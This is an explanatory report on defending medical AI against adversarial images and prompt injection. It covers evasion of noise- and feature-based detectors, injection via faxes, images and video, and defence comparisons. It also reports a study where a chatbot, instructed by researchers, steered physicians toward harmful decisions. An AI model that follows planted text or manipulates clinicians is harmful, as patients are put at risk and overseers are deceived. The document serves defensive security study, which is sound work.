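Validation software checks that the file opens, the header describes a chest X-ray, the image has the expected size and brightness range, and the patient and examination numbers match an order in the booking system. This last check is probably the most useful against an intruder, who can write a plausible header but may not control the booking system. The software can also flag an X-ray that is already on file under another patient's name. It won't detect an adversarial example made from the right patient's X-ray, because the header is genuine and the brightness values are normal.

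Hospitals need to detect unusual inputs even when they are not under attack. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that photographs of the outside of the eye, and even chest X-rays, can end up in a workflow meant for retinal images. A classifier with two possible outputs will assign one of them to any image, including these.

A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an image is of a kind it is meant to assess. *A Candidate Verification Gate for Reducing False-Positive Staging* describes pressure-ulcer grading software that wrongly found ulcers in 23.6% of 1,138 images of normal skin. Its confidence exceeded 90% in 44.1% of those false positives.

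A common alternative uses the network's features, the numbers it calculates just before its answer. The supplier records their average, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how they vary together. The software then measures how far a new image's features, *z*, are from the average:

*D* = √( (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ) ).

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, an image with a value of 18 has a distance of 4, and software with a limit of 3 would flag it. Medical scans should suit this method because hospitals take them with dedicated equipment in standard positions. But, like outlier screening of training data, the method can also flag rare diseases and unusual anatomy.

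### A detector that adds noise

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, built a detector on the idea that an adversarial pattern is more fragile than the image underneath. They studied directional attacks, which push a model towards a chosen wrong answer, such as "healthy" for a patient with pneumonia. The detector works as follows:

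1. The classifier gives the image a score between 0 and 1.
2. The software adds weak random noise, with a standard deviation of 3% of the brightness range, and the classifier scores the noisy image. The software repeats this eight times and takes the median.
3. If the score has changed by more than a threshold, the software flags the image. The standard threshold is twice the standard deviation of the changes that noise causes in unaltered images.

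An altered X-ray of a patient with pneumonia might score 0.40 and return to 0.85 once noise has disrupted the pattern, while an unaltered X-ray might move only from 0.90 to 0.88.

The researchers used 5,856 chest X-rays of children, 3,200 retinal photographs and 7,023 brain MRI scans, with three networks for each image type. They ran the one-step gradient attack, two repeated versions of it and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of unaltered images. Across the combinations of attack, image type and network, its detection rate ranged from 81.7% for a one-step attack on retinal photographs to 99.8% for DeepFool on brain scans.

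These figures leave out failed attacks and images that the classifier had already misread. For one chest X-ray model, the researchers also report a detection rate of 86.1% across all 624 test images. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, since they don't change the patient's result, but a hospital can't know in advance which images its classifier will misread.

A bigger limitation is that the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. The attacks also stopped as soon as the classifier changed its answer. Noise can probably reverse that change most easily when the image has only just crossed the decision boundary, and an attacker who knew about the detector would continue past that point. The researchers claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the method, but they did not report trying one. They acknowledge that small amounts of noise would be less effective against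 a visible patch.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

Researchers had already broken a very similar detector in 2019. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) also measured how noise changed a network's outputs, and reported catching 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs with fewer than 1% false alarms. To evade it, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, calculated the network's average outputs, with and without noise, for normal images of the class they wanted to imitate. They then searched for altered images that matched both averages.

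In their tests, the original detector caught more than 96% of ordinary attacks when the noise was strong enough, but at most 2.2% of the new ones, even with a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. They trained another detector on the new attacks, and it caught 62.7% of them, but it caught only 1.7% when they aimed a further attack at it.

The radiology detector might hold up better, since it uses different images and networks. But its classifier has only two classes, which gives an attacker fewer outputs to imitate. Attacked images also don't always react strongly to noise. *Secure yet fragile* applies a defence to medical vision–language models that looks for images whose internal representation moves unusually little when the software adds noise. If some attacked images react too strongly and others too weakly, an attacker can probably make one that reacts normally.

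A study of medical images also produced a clear negative result for feature-based detectors. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, Yao, He and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary attacks push a medical image's features far in one consistent direction, which makes the attacked images easy to detect. They then changed the attack so that it also tried to keep the features close to those of normal images. The attacker knew the classifier's parameters but not which detector was in use, and could change each pixel by only about one grey level.

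On chest X-rays, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 100% against a standard repeated attack and 0% against the version that hid its features. An AUROC of 0% means the detector rated every altered X-ray as more normal than every genuine one. A hospital could also flag images that look unusually normal, but an attacker who learned of this could aim for the middle of the range. Most of the other detectors, tested on X-rays, retinal photographs and brain CT scans, scored below 80%.

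Tramèr (2021) gave a theoretical reason to expect such failures, proving in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. If a system either flags or correctly classifies every image changed by up to ε, it can be used to correctly classify any image that an attacker has changed by up to ε/2. The method is to search within ε/2 of the attacked image for one the detector accepts. The search must succeed because that region contains the original, which the detector accepts. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, so the system classifies it correctly.

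The search would take far too long to be useful, but it shows that building a robust detector is nearly as hard as building a robust classifier. Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. A supplier that reports near-perfect detection should therefore expect detailed questions about how it tested the detector.

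In a proper test, the attacker has the detector's code and threshold, and an attack succeeds only if it both fools the classifier and gets past the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which is not a medical study, comes closer to this. The researchers trained a detector on one kind of attack, tested it on four others and also ran attacks that took the detector into account. Detecting unfamiliar attacks is useful evidence, but those attacks weren't designed to avoid detection. Testers have to tailor the attack to the detector, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they defeated thirteen defences.

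### Cleaned images and second opinions

Purification software cleans every image, so it doesn't have to detect which ones are suspicious. JPEG compression and smoothing require the least computation, but they barely helped in the chest X-ray experiments by Pal and colleagues, where the AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.465 at best.

A diffusion model can be used to remove an attacker's pattern from an image. The software adds enough noise to drown out the pattern, and the model then removes the noise and reconstructs a plausible image. *NADD* (2026) describes a trade-off in which more noise removes more of the attack, but the reconstructed image may end up in a different class. In an X-ray, the faint line at the edge of a collapsed lung could disappear. The radiologist should therefore always see the original image.

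Purification methods that take little compute are much less effective when the attacker expects them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on images of shopping pages that an AI agent had to read. With JPEG compression, accuracy under attack was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

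Diffusion models take more computation to attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) used about 2,000 hours of graphics card time for one experiment, though a later attack succeeded with two cards in two days. The computation needed might deter someone who wants to alter a single X-ray.

However, an attack built against one purifier may also work against others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, built attacks against one diffusion purifier and tried them on other purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. All the tests used the same classifier, so keeping the purifier secret may offer little protection if the attacker has a copy of the classifier. The attacks probably transfer because all purifiers try to preserve the features the classifier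 needs to recognise an image, so changes to those features survive purification.

Comparing several models runs into the same problem. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* reports that images altered to fool one network also fooled another of the same family 72% to 82% of the time for conventional networks and 91% to 93% of the time for vision transformers. These figures are only a rough guide, because the networks had learned from everyday photographs and the researchers had not adapted them to the medical tasks. The researchers also did not test whether attacks transfer between the two families, which a hospital would need to know before pairing two different designs.

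Models also disagree when there is no attack. If two classifiers are each right on 95% of X-rays and make their mistakes independently, exactly one of them is wrong on

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, or 9.5%,

of images. A hospital that takes 300 X-rays a day would have to look into about 28 disagreements daily.

### Why almost every alarm is false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal scans, and that one scan in 100,000 has been altered. These are invented figures, and real attacks may be much rarer. The chance that a flagged scan is a real attack is

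(0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00095,

or about one in 1,050. At 300 scans a day, staff would see three false alarms a day and roughly one real one a year. They would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before the real one arrived. The same arithmetic applies to filters for text prompts.

| Arrangement | False alarms per 100,000 scans | Chance of catching the attack | Share of alarms that are real |
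|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,050 |
| One detector with the average rates from the radiology study | 3,000 | 94.8% | 1 in 3,170 |
| Two independent checks, both must flag | 10 | 90% | 1 in 12 |
| Two checks, with the second repeating half of the first's false alarms | 500 | 90% | 1 in 555 |

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. A scanner signature is a good candidate because it doesn't depend on what the patient's chest looks like. Two detectors that use the same classifier's features are a poor pair, since a patient with a metal implant could easily set off both. If both checks must flag a scan to raise the alarm, an informed attacker needs to evade only one. If either check can raise the alarm, the attacker has to evade both, but false alarms nearly double.

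Ordinary human reading also reduces the burden. If security staff spent 30 minutes on each of the 1,000 false alarms, they would need 500 hours. If a radiologist instead spent one minute on each flagged scan, and passed it to security only when the classifier's answer was clearly wrong, that would take about 17 hours. Much of that time isn't extra work, because the radiologist would have to read those scans anyway. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of the flagged normal scans, security staff investigate about 50 of them, which takes another 25 hours, and about one in 54 of the cases that reach them is a real attack.

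### What to do with a flagged scan

Software that refuses to process flagged scans can harm patients even when no attack on the classifier succeeds. If an X-ray showing a collapsed lung is flagged and left in an error folder, the patient waits longer for care. Refusal also makes the service easy to disrupt, because an attacker who can alter images only has to make enough of them look suspicious and doesn't need to fool the classifier.

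The safer response is to withhold the classifier's score but still send the scan to a radiologist. The worklist should show "no AI result", because a blank or a low score could falsely reassure the radiologist. At three flagged scans a day, a radiologist can promptly review each one in its original form. Meanwhile, the software can request a fresh copy from the scanner and compare the two. A difference would be much stronger evidence of tampering than the detector's score. If the copies match, the scan may have been flagged because of an unusual patient, a faulty scanner or a change made before the scanner saved the image.

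The number of flagged scans read promptly needs a limit, or an attacker could flood the front of the queue and delay everyone else. If false alarms occur independently and average three a day, ten or more in one day should happen by chance only about once every two and a half years. A hospital could treat ten alarms in a day as a sign of an attack or a broken scanner, turn off AI prioritisation, and order the list by the referring doctors' urgency ratings.

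An insurer that uses AI to approve procedures can be stricter with routine claims and hold flagged images for a human reviewer, since a day's delay in approving a non-urgent operation usually does little harm. It should still not reject the claim automatically, because nearly all flagged images would come from honest doctors if attacks were as rare as in the example. If 2% of submitted images were altered, as in the earlier insurance example, the same detector would be far more useful because about two in three alarms would be real.

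## Defending language models and AI agents used in care

The X-ray classifier can only return a score, but hospitals also use language models that summarise letters, answer patients' questions and, as AI agents, change records. An attacker can influence these models with ordinary sentences, without knowing about pixels or gradients. Some defences make the model harder to manipulate, and others limit the harm when an attack succeeds.

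### Why a language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Most hospital software keeps commands and data apart. When a clerk registers a patient, the program sends the database a fixed command and passes the surname in a separate field. If someone types a database command as the surname, the database stores it as text instead of running it.

A language model has no such field. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents into one sequence of tokens, *t*₁ to *tₙ*, and the model calculates the probability of each possible next token from all of them:

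P(*tₙ₊₁* | *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *tₙ*).

Developers can put markers around a document, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples what they usually mean. A sentence in a referral letter can therefore affect the answer as much as the developer's instructions. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, conclude that this problem is probably fundamental to these models and not easy to fix.

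Separating instructions from data is harder in medicine because clinical documents are full of legitimate instructions. If a surgeon writes that the patient should stop aspirin a week before an operation, a useful summary has to include that instruction. An attacker can exploit this by writing a false recommendation in normal clinical language, without giving the model any command.

Untrusted text can reach a model in several ways:

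- Faxes, referral letters and records from other hospitals. Software converts scans to text, and may pick up print that is too small or faint for a person to notice.
- Portal messages and intake forms, which a patient, or anyone with the patient's login, can write.
- Images, which can contain writing in the picture or in the file's metadata.
- Retrieved documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection, such as clinical guidelines, and adds the best matches to the model's input. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, a benchmark of 9,697 medical test cases, include poisoned guideline updates among their attacks.
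- Other software, such as a malicious browser extension or another AI agent.

Researchers call an attack direct if the malicious text is in the user's request and indirect if it is in something else the model retrieves or receives.

### How often the attacks work

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025, is the best-known medical study. Researchers from institutions including Asan Medical Center and Inha University in South Korea simulated 216 conversations between patients and chatbots, half of them controls. In the other 108, attacks tried to make the chatbot recommend something unsafe, such as red ginseng during cancer treatment or thalidomide in pregnancy, sometimes by citing invented studies. The study reported that the attacks succeeded in 102 of these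 conversations (94.4%).

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe recommendation in all 36 of their attacked conversations. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36, and always refused to recommend thalidomide. Two turns later, after the patient asked about safety, the manipulated advice persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations.

The threat model assumes an attacker who can change the patient's message before it reaches the chatbot. In a second experiment, the researchers simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden text to the first message. An attacker with this much access could probably also rewrite the chatbot's reply on the screen without manipulating the model. The study therefore shows how easily the models follow planted text, but provides less evidence about how much injection adds to the danger of a compromised browser.

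The second experiment used only the thalidomide scenario, with five attacked runs on each of three leading models of 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all five, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed four. Press accounts reported these results as "80% to 100%", but the percentages are very uncertain with so few runs. Five failures out of five are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 48%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

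Attackers can also deliver instructions through images. Clusmann and colleagues placed written instructions in or alongside images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy images and tissue slides from 18 patients, and ran 594 attacks on four models from 2024. The attacks raised the share of cancers that GPT-4o missed from 22% to 89%, and the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed from 17% to 57%. Tiny or low-contrast writing worked about as well as obvious writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low contrast made the attack much weaker on the two Claude models. The researchers point out that hospitals routinely receive images from outside, sometimes on CD, so an attacker might not need access to the hospital's network.

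With video, an attacker can also choose when misleading text appears. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips of operations and endoscopies. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% to 45% when the request included misleading text, and to 50% when false text stayed on screen throughout the clip. It fell by less than 10 points when the on-screen text appeared only briefly, at the start or end.

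All of these models are old as of October 2026. The closest test of newer ones is *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which covers medical agents built on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports that newer generations completed more clinical tasks but were no more secure overall, and that direct attacks generally worked better than indirect ones. The leading commercial models released in 2026 may be considerably more secure, but searches in October found no published medical injection tests of them.

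### Markers, filters and special training

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) provide the most useful comparison of defences. They took 591 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions, and added to each patient record a passage supporting a randomly chosen wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage they tried, two were commands to the model and six were attempts to persuade it, such as a note attributing the wrong answer to a team of specialists.

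They tested two open models, Qwen3.8 and Llama 3.3, alone and in teams that discuss each case before answering. The table shows how often a correct answer changed to the attacker's choice. The last column shows how each defence affected the Llama team's accuracy when there was no attack.

| Defence | Single Qwen | Single Llama | Llama team | Llama team's accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
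| None | 28.7% | 52.2% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Markers around the record | 30.3% | 53.6% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| Warning in the instructions | 20.1% | 51.0% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Task repeated after the record | 23.6% | 52.6% | 55.5% | 78.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 (blocks suspicious records) | 18.3% | 27.5% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor (removes suspicious text) | 14.3% | 17.7% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign (trained to resist injection) | Not tested | 48.9% | 54.7% | 61.9% |
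| Separate check against the patient's findings | 4.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

**Separating instructions from data** with markers did not help at all. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's voluntary guide sensibly recommends that hospitals keep the two apart, but these results suggest that a hospital should not accept markers alone as evidence of protection.

Some products can remove an unnecessary route for attacks on the model. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes a redesigned healthcare workflow in which the server no longer includes fields from the user's browser in the instructions it builds. Attackers can still change those fields, but the changes don't reach the model. The redesign can't exclude the doctor's free-text notes, because the model has to process them.

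Input filters worked better against commands than against persuasion. The Llama systems almost always followed the two commands, so those two attacks account for about 25 of the single model's 52 percentage points. PromptGuard 2 lowered the rate by about the same amount, to 27.5%, which suggests that it caught the commands and little else. PromptArmor did better on these questions but flagged nothing on two other benchmarks, whose misleading passages use only persuasion. Filters can also interrupt care. PromptGuard 2 prevents the planted wrong answer by blocking the whole record, which leaves the doctor with no answer.

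**Training a model to rank instructions by source** is meant to make it put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a document, which the markers cannot enforce. Developers typically show the model documents with planted commands and reward it for continuing with the original task. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to follow only trusted instructions, barely reduced the success of the attacks, and the team of agents built on it lost almost 20 points of accuracy on unattacked cases.

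Such training may still be useful despite this poor result, because six of the eight attacks contained no command for the model to rank. A forged specialist opinion, for example, appears in the record where a genuine one would, so a model that correctly treats the record as information can still rely on it. Commercial developers may also have better training methods than those used for this open model.

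Having several models discuss a case does not replace these defences, because every model reads the same planted text. A majority of the Llama team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model look for malicious content in the image and correct the first copy's answer, but this did not reliably help either. In the surgical study, asking models to reason step by step raised one model's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered another's from 50% to 37%.

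The tests of existing defences in the table were not adaptive. The attacker wrote each passage once, without knowing which defence was in use, so the figures probably overstate how well the filters work.

### Checking claims and limiting answers

Sakib and colleagues noticed that a model which had followed a planted passage usually rejected it when they asked it to judge the passage separately, against the patient's findings. Their own defence makes use of this:

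1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a test result, or a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model checks whether any of the judgments support the system's answer. If none do, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model compares every judgment with the findings and its own medical knowledge.
4. The software removes the unsupported judgments, and the original system answers again.

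This defence lowered the attacks' success rate on MedQA to between 4% and 7%, at a cost of about $2 per 1,000 records. In an adaptive test, where the attacker could see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times, attacks succeeded in 27% to 35% of 100 cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. A person chatting with a patient-facing system can retry in this way, while someone who sends a fax usually can't see the result.

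The defence also discards good advice. On one set of very hard questions, the system was right 37% of the time without help and 83% when the record included a true note pointing to the correct answer. With the defence on, accuracy fell to 52%, because the checking model removed many true notes it could not confirm. This is a serious drawback in a hospital, where a specialist's letter is most valuable when it contains new information. The defence also does not check findings, so an attacker gets past it by forging a potassium result instead of an opinion.

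**Grounding** ties an answer to controlled references, such as the hospital's own guidelines or drug list. Alber and colleagues built one such check using a knowledge graph, but they tested it on poisoned training text, and injected text may produce different errors. Grounding only helps if attackers cannot edit the references. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends access controls, integrity checks and version records for any collection that a model searches. These references also can't confirm a claim about one patient, such as a bad reaction to penicillin last month.

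Fixed output formats limit what a manipulated model can output. If software that sorts referral letters can return only "urgent", "routine" or "unclear", a planted sentence can't make it reveal another patient's record or pass a hidden command to the next program. But the sentence can still make it return "routine" for an urgent case. The attacks on MedQA questions succeeded in up to 61% of cases, even though the models could choose only from a few listed answers.

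Output filters can be ordinary software. A rule that checks each suggested drug against the patient's pregnancy status would block thalidomide for a pregnant patient, however convincing the invented study was. It would probably allow red ginseng, although Lee and colleagues' attacks promoting it succeeded in all 45 conversations. Such rules are good at stopping well-known dangers but often miss wrong advice that sounds plausible.

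Tests of all these defences should report harm as well as the number of successful attacks. Lee, Jang and Choi found that a defence that reduces harmful answers overall does not always reduce severely harmful ones. A language model judged the answers, and their main results are deliberately pessimistic because they count its unusable judgments, about 27% of the total, as unsafe. When Sakib and colleagues ran their defence on free-text answers from this benchmark, between 12% and 20% were still harmful, a much weaker result than on multiple-choice questions.

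### What safety reminders can do

A reminder is the easiest defence to add, since the developer only has to write a sentence or two in the model's instructions. Medical Economics (2025) reported on a Mount Sinai test in which researchers planted invented medical details in the input. A one-line caution that the input might contain inaccuracies cut GPT-4o's errors from 53% to 23%.

A much larger study, led by Mount Sinai and published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, tested reminding models to verify a request or refer it to someone else when it conflicted with safety. According to *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026), harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 open models, and 19 of the 20 improved. The researchers collected more than 10 million answers by repeating 601 prepared cases under different conditions.

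The study measured whether models obeyed unsafe instructions. It did not test deployed systems or whether models could spot a forged sentence in a long record, and the researchers say it does not estimate clinical risk. The reminders were worthwhile because they took so little effort, but they prevented only about four in ten harmful choices.

Answers also varied between runs. When the researchers repeated the same case ten times, the type of answer stayed the same throughout in 80.4% of groups. In the rest it changed, sometimes from safe to potentially harmful. A hospital that tests each scenario once could easily pass a system that fails on the next attempt.

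The effect of reminders seems to depend heavily on the model. When Clusmann and colleagues told four models to answer ethically, the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 64.8% to 27.8%, but the other three models did not improve significantly. The warning in the table above helped Qwen but had almost no effect on Llama.

### Controls that hold when an agent is deceived

Even a 4% success rate is too high if the attacker can keep trying. If each forged letter has a 4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 17 letters give the attacker an even chance:

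1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50.

Agents therefore need controls outside the language model. If an agent's account has no permission to cancel prescriptions, the records system will reject the request no matter how many times the agent repeats it.

*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a digital security company. The survey found that 28% of organisations had agents in production, and 72% of leaders said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Imprivata has an interest in such findings, but the second figure suggests a basic problem, because a hospital can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about.

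Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. In 2024, a transcription agent joined a meeting of doctors at an Ontario hospital through an old calendar invitation, recorded details of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. The restrictions that help against injection also help against mistakes like this.

The first defence is **minimum permissions**, or least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. An agent that drafts notes, for example, can only read the relevant record and save a draft. The records system has to enforce these limits because the model may not follow an instruction not to change prescriptions. Permissions can also be short-lived. When a letter arrives, the hospital could give the agent a credential that works for ten minutes and opens only that patient's record, so an instruction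 planted in the letter can't make the agent open other patients' files.

When agents work together, one agent can use another's permissions to do things it isn't allowed to do itself. For example, a scheduling agent with few rights might ask a records agent with many rights to act on its behalf. The records agent should check what the scheduling agent is allowed to do before it acts. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also warns that a deceived agent can inject instructions into others, so agents should trust each other's messages no more than they trust outside documents.

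**Human approval** covers actions that the agent may prepare but not complete. The council's minimum list includes changes to the medical record, orders for drugs or tests, changes to treatment plans, messages to patients, billing, access to records beyond the immediate case and anything hard to undo. For critical-risk agents, a person should approve each action separately. For high-risk agents, people may approve categories of action, with each action logged.

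The approval screen should take its details from the records system rather than from the agent's description, because a deceived agent could describe cancelling a prescription as a routine update. The approval should apply only to the exact order on the screen, so that any later change needs a new approval. Even with these precautions, a busy clinician may approve a bad order out of habit.

**Separate identities** let a hospital tell one agent's actions from another's and disable one without stopping the rest. The council wants each log entry to identify both the agent and the person who authorised it to work. The action log should record what the agent read, what it tried to change, what triggered the attempt and whether the system allowed it. Refused requests are especially useful to log because they may be the first sign of an attack.

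An agent's stated reasoning is weaker evidence. In the surgical study, models described the colour, flow, source and amount of bleeding before giving a verdict, and the planted writing corrupted those descriptions as well as the verdicts. A log of such reasoning might therefore look coherent even when the reasoning has been corrupted.

**A stop procedure** has to protect the patient as well as switch off the software. If an agent is replacing one blood-pressure drug with another and staff stop it after it has cancelled the old one, the patient could be left with neither. The council asks for a way to interrupt a sequence of actions, hold the remaining ones for review and preserve evidence, without harming patients. It wants hospitals to assign this job to named roles and test the procedure at least once a year. A useful test would stop the agent halfway through a change of drug, then check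 the patient's actual medication list.

None of the medical studies above measured how much these controls reduce harm, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning. Tests of whole agents are also easy to get wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-scored recorded runs from a benchmark and found that one scoring method gave an attack success rate of 21.7% when the true figure was 1.2%. The method counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the use was harmless. In a hospital, it would count opening a prescription the same as cancelling it if the agent used one tool for both.

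### A referral letter that tries to stop a prescription

In a hypothetical case, a man takes apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. A letter forged to look as if it came from a heart clinic arrives by fax. An AI agent reads incoming letters, files them and writes summaries for his doctor.

The attacker could put a command to the software in tiny print at the foot of the page. Or the letter could state, in normal clinical language, that the heart clinic has decided to stop the apixaban. The defences would probably respond as follows:

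| Control | Hidden command | False recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Likely to catch it | Likely to miss it |
| Check against the patient's findings | Likely to reject it | May reject it, but may also reject a genuine change |
| No permission to change prescriptions | Stops the cancellation | Stops the cancellation |
| Pharmacist's approval, if the agent may propose changes | Stops it if the pharmacist checks | Stops it if the pharmacist checks |
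| Action log and stop procedure | Limit further harm | Limit further harm |

Suppose the letter contains the false recommendation, the filter misses it and the agent tries to cancel the drug. The records system refuses the request because the agent's account can read the medication list but not change it. The minimum permission stops the attack even though the model acted on the false recommendation.

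A hospital that wants more help from the agent might let it propose changes. The cancellation then waits in a queue and the patient's prescription stays active. The pharmacist sees the current prescription, the proposed change and the original letter, then phones the heart clinic. The pharmacist uses the number in the hospital's directory because the number on the letter could belong to the attacker. When the clinic says it sent no such letter, the pharmacist rejects the change.

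Even with restricted permissions, the agent may still write in its summary that the heart clinic has stopped the apixaban, and a doctor who trusts the summary could cancel the drug themselves. The software can reduce this risk by showing the sentence from the letter beside the summary and marking any change of medication as unconfirmed until someone has contacted the sender.

Security staff can also investigate the refused or rejected request. They can search the log for other letters from the same fax number, pause the agent and send incoming letters to clerks while they check whether the agent has handled other forgeries.

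## Clinician review, monitoring and recovery after an attack

In the apixaban example, the attack fails because a pharmacist phones the clinic. Experiments suggest that it is risky to assume a doctor will catch an AI system's mistakes in a similar way, especially when someone has designed them to look convincing. Hospital leaders often make this assumption, according to *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026).

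### Radiologists and altered mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained neural networks to add signs of cancer to normal mammograms and to remove them from mammograms of women with cancer. The altered images reversed a classifier's answer in 69.1% of the cases it had got right. Removing signs of cancer reversed the answer in 95.5% of cases, and adding them did so in 65.5%.

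Five breast imaging specialists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and said whether each was real. Afterwards they studied 100 examples, each showing a genuine image, its altered version and the difference between the two, and repeated the test with 440 new images.

| Reader's experience | Altered images spotted, before → after training | Genuine images accepted as real, before → after training |
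|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

On average, the readers spotted 46% of the altered images before training and 49% after. The reader with 13 years' experience improved, but also rejected half of the genuine mammograms. At that rate, a hospital that takes 300 images a day would have about 150 false suspicions daily.

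The readers knew they had to judge whether images were real, whereas a radiologist on an ordinary shift isn't thinking about that. They weren't asked to make diagnoses, so the study doesn't show how many patients would have been misdiagnosed. A radiologist at work might do better when earlier scans or clinical notes show that a tumour has appeared or vanished implausibly. The results are broadly consistent with the CT-GAN study, in which altered scans misled radiologists even after a warning.

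### Physicians and a hostile assistant

Unlike an image, a chatbot can argue for its answer. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint dated 7 October, tested whether expertise protects physicians against deliberately misleading advice from an AI model. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, and gave them anonymised cases from that field. Each physician made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions with help from an AI model.

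Without telling the physicians, the researchers instructed the model to steer them towards the correct options in one condition and towards harmful options in the other. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful. Every physician worked under both conditions.

| Result | Helpful instructions | Hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
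| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51) across 2,485 decisions. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

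This is strong evidence that a doctor's approval is not enough to make a compromised chatbot safe. But the comparison is between a hostile assistant and a helpful one, so it doesn't show how often the physicians would have chosen a harmful option without AI. The physicians also had no nurse or live patient to contradict the model. The attacker controlled the model's instructions throughout, which takes more access than sending a forged letter. A rogue employee at the supplier or an intruder in its systems could have that access.

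Physicians cope better with bad advice when it is not deliberate. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases in which an AI system's advice was often poor. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, whereas always following the system would have achieved 31.8%. The system was not designed to persuade them, which probably explains much of the difference from the October preprint.

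The evidence on experience is also mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reported that experienced primary care doctors resisted incorrect AI advice better than medical students did. Both findings may be right, because students and doctors differ in knowledge much more than two specialists do, and a hostile model can adapt its argument to an expert.

### Automation bias and the order of reading

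Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output without checking it enough. It can make a doctor act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

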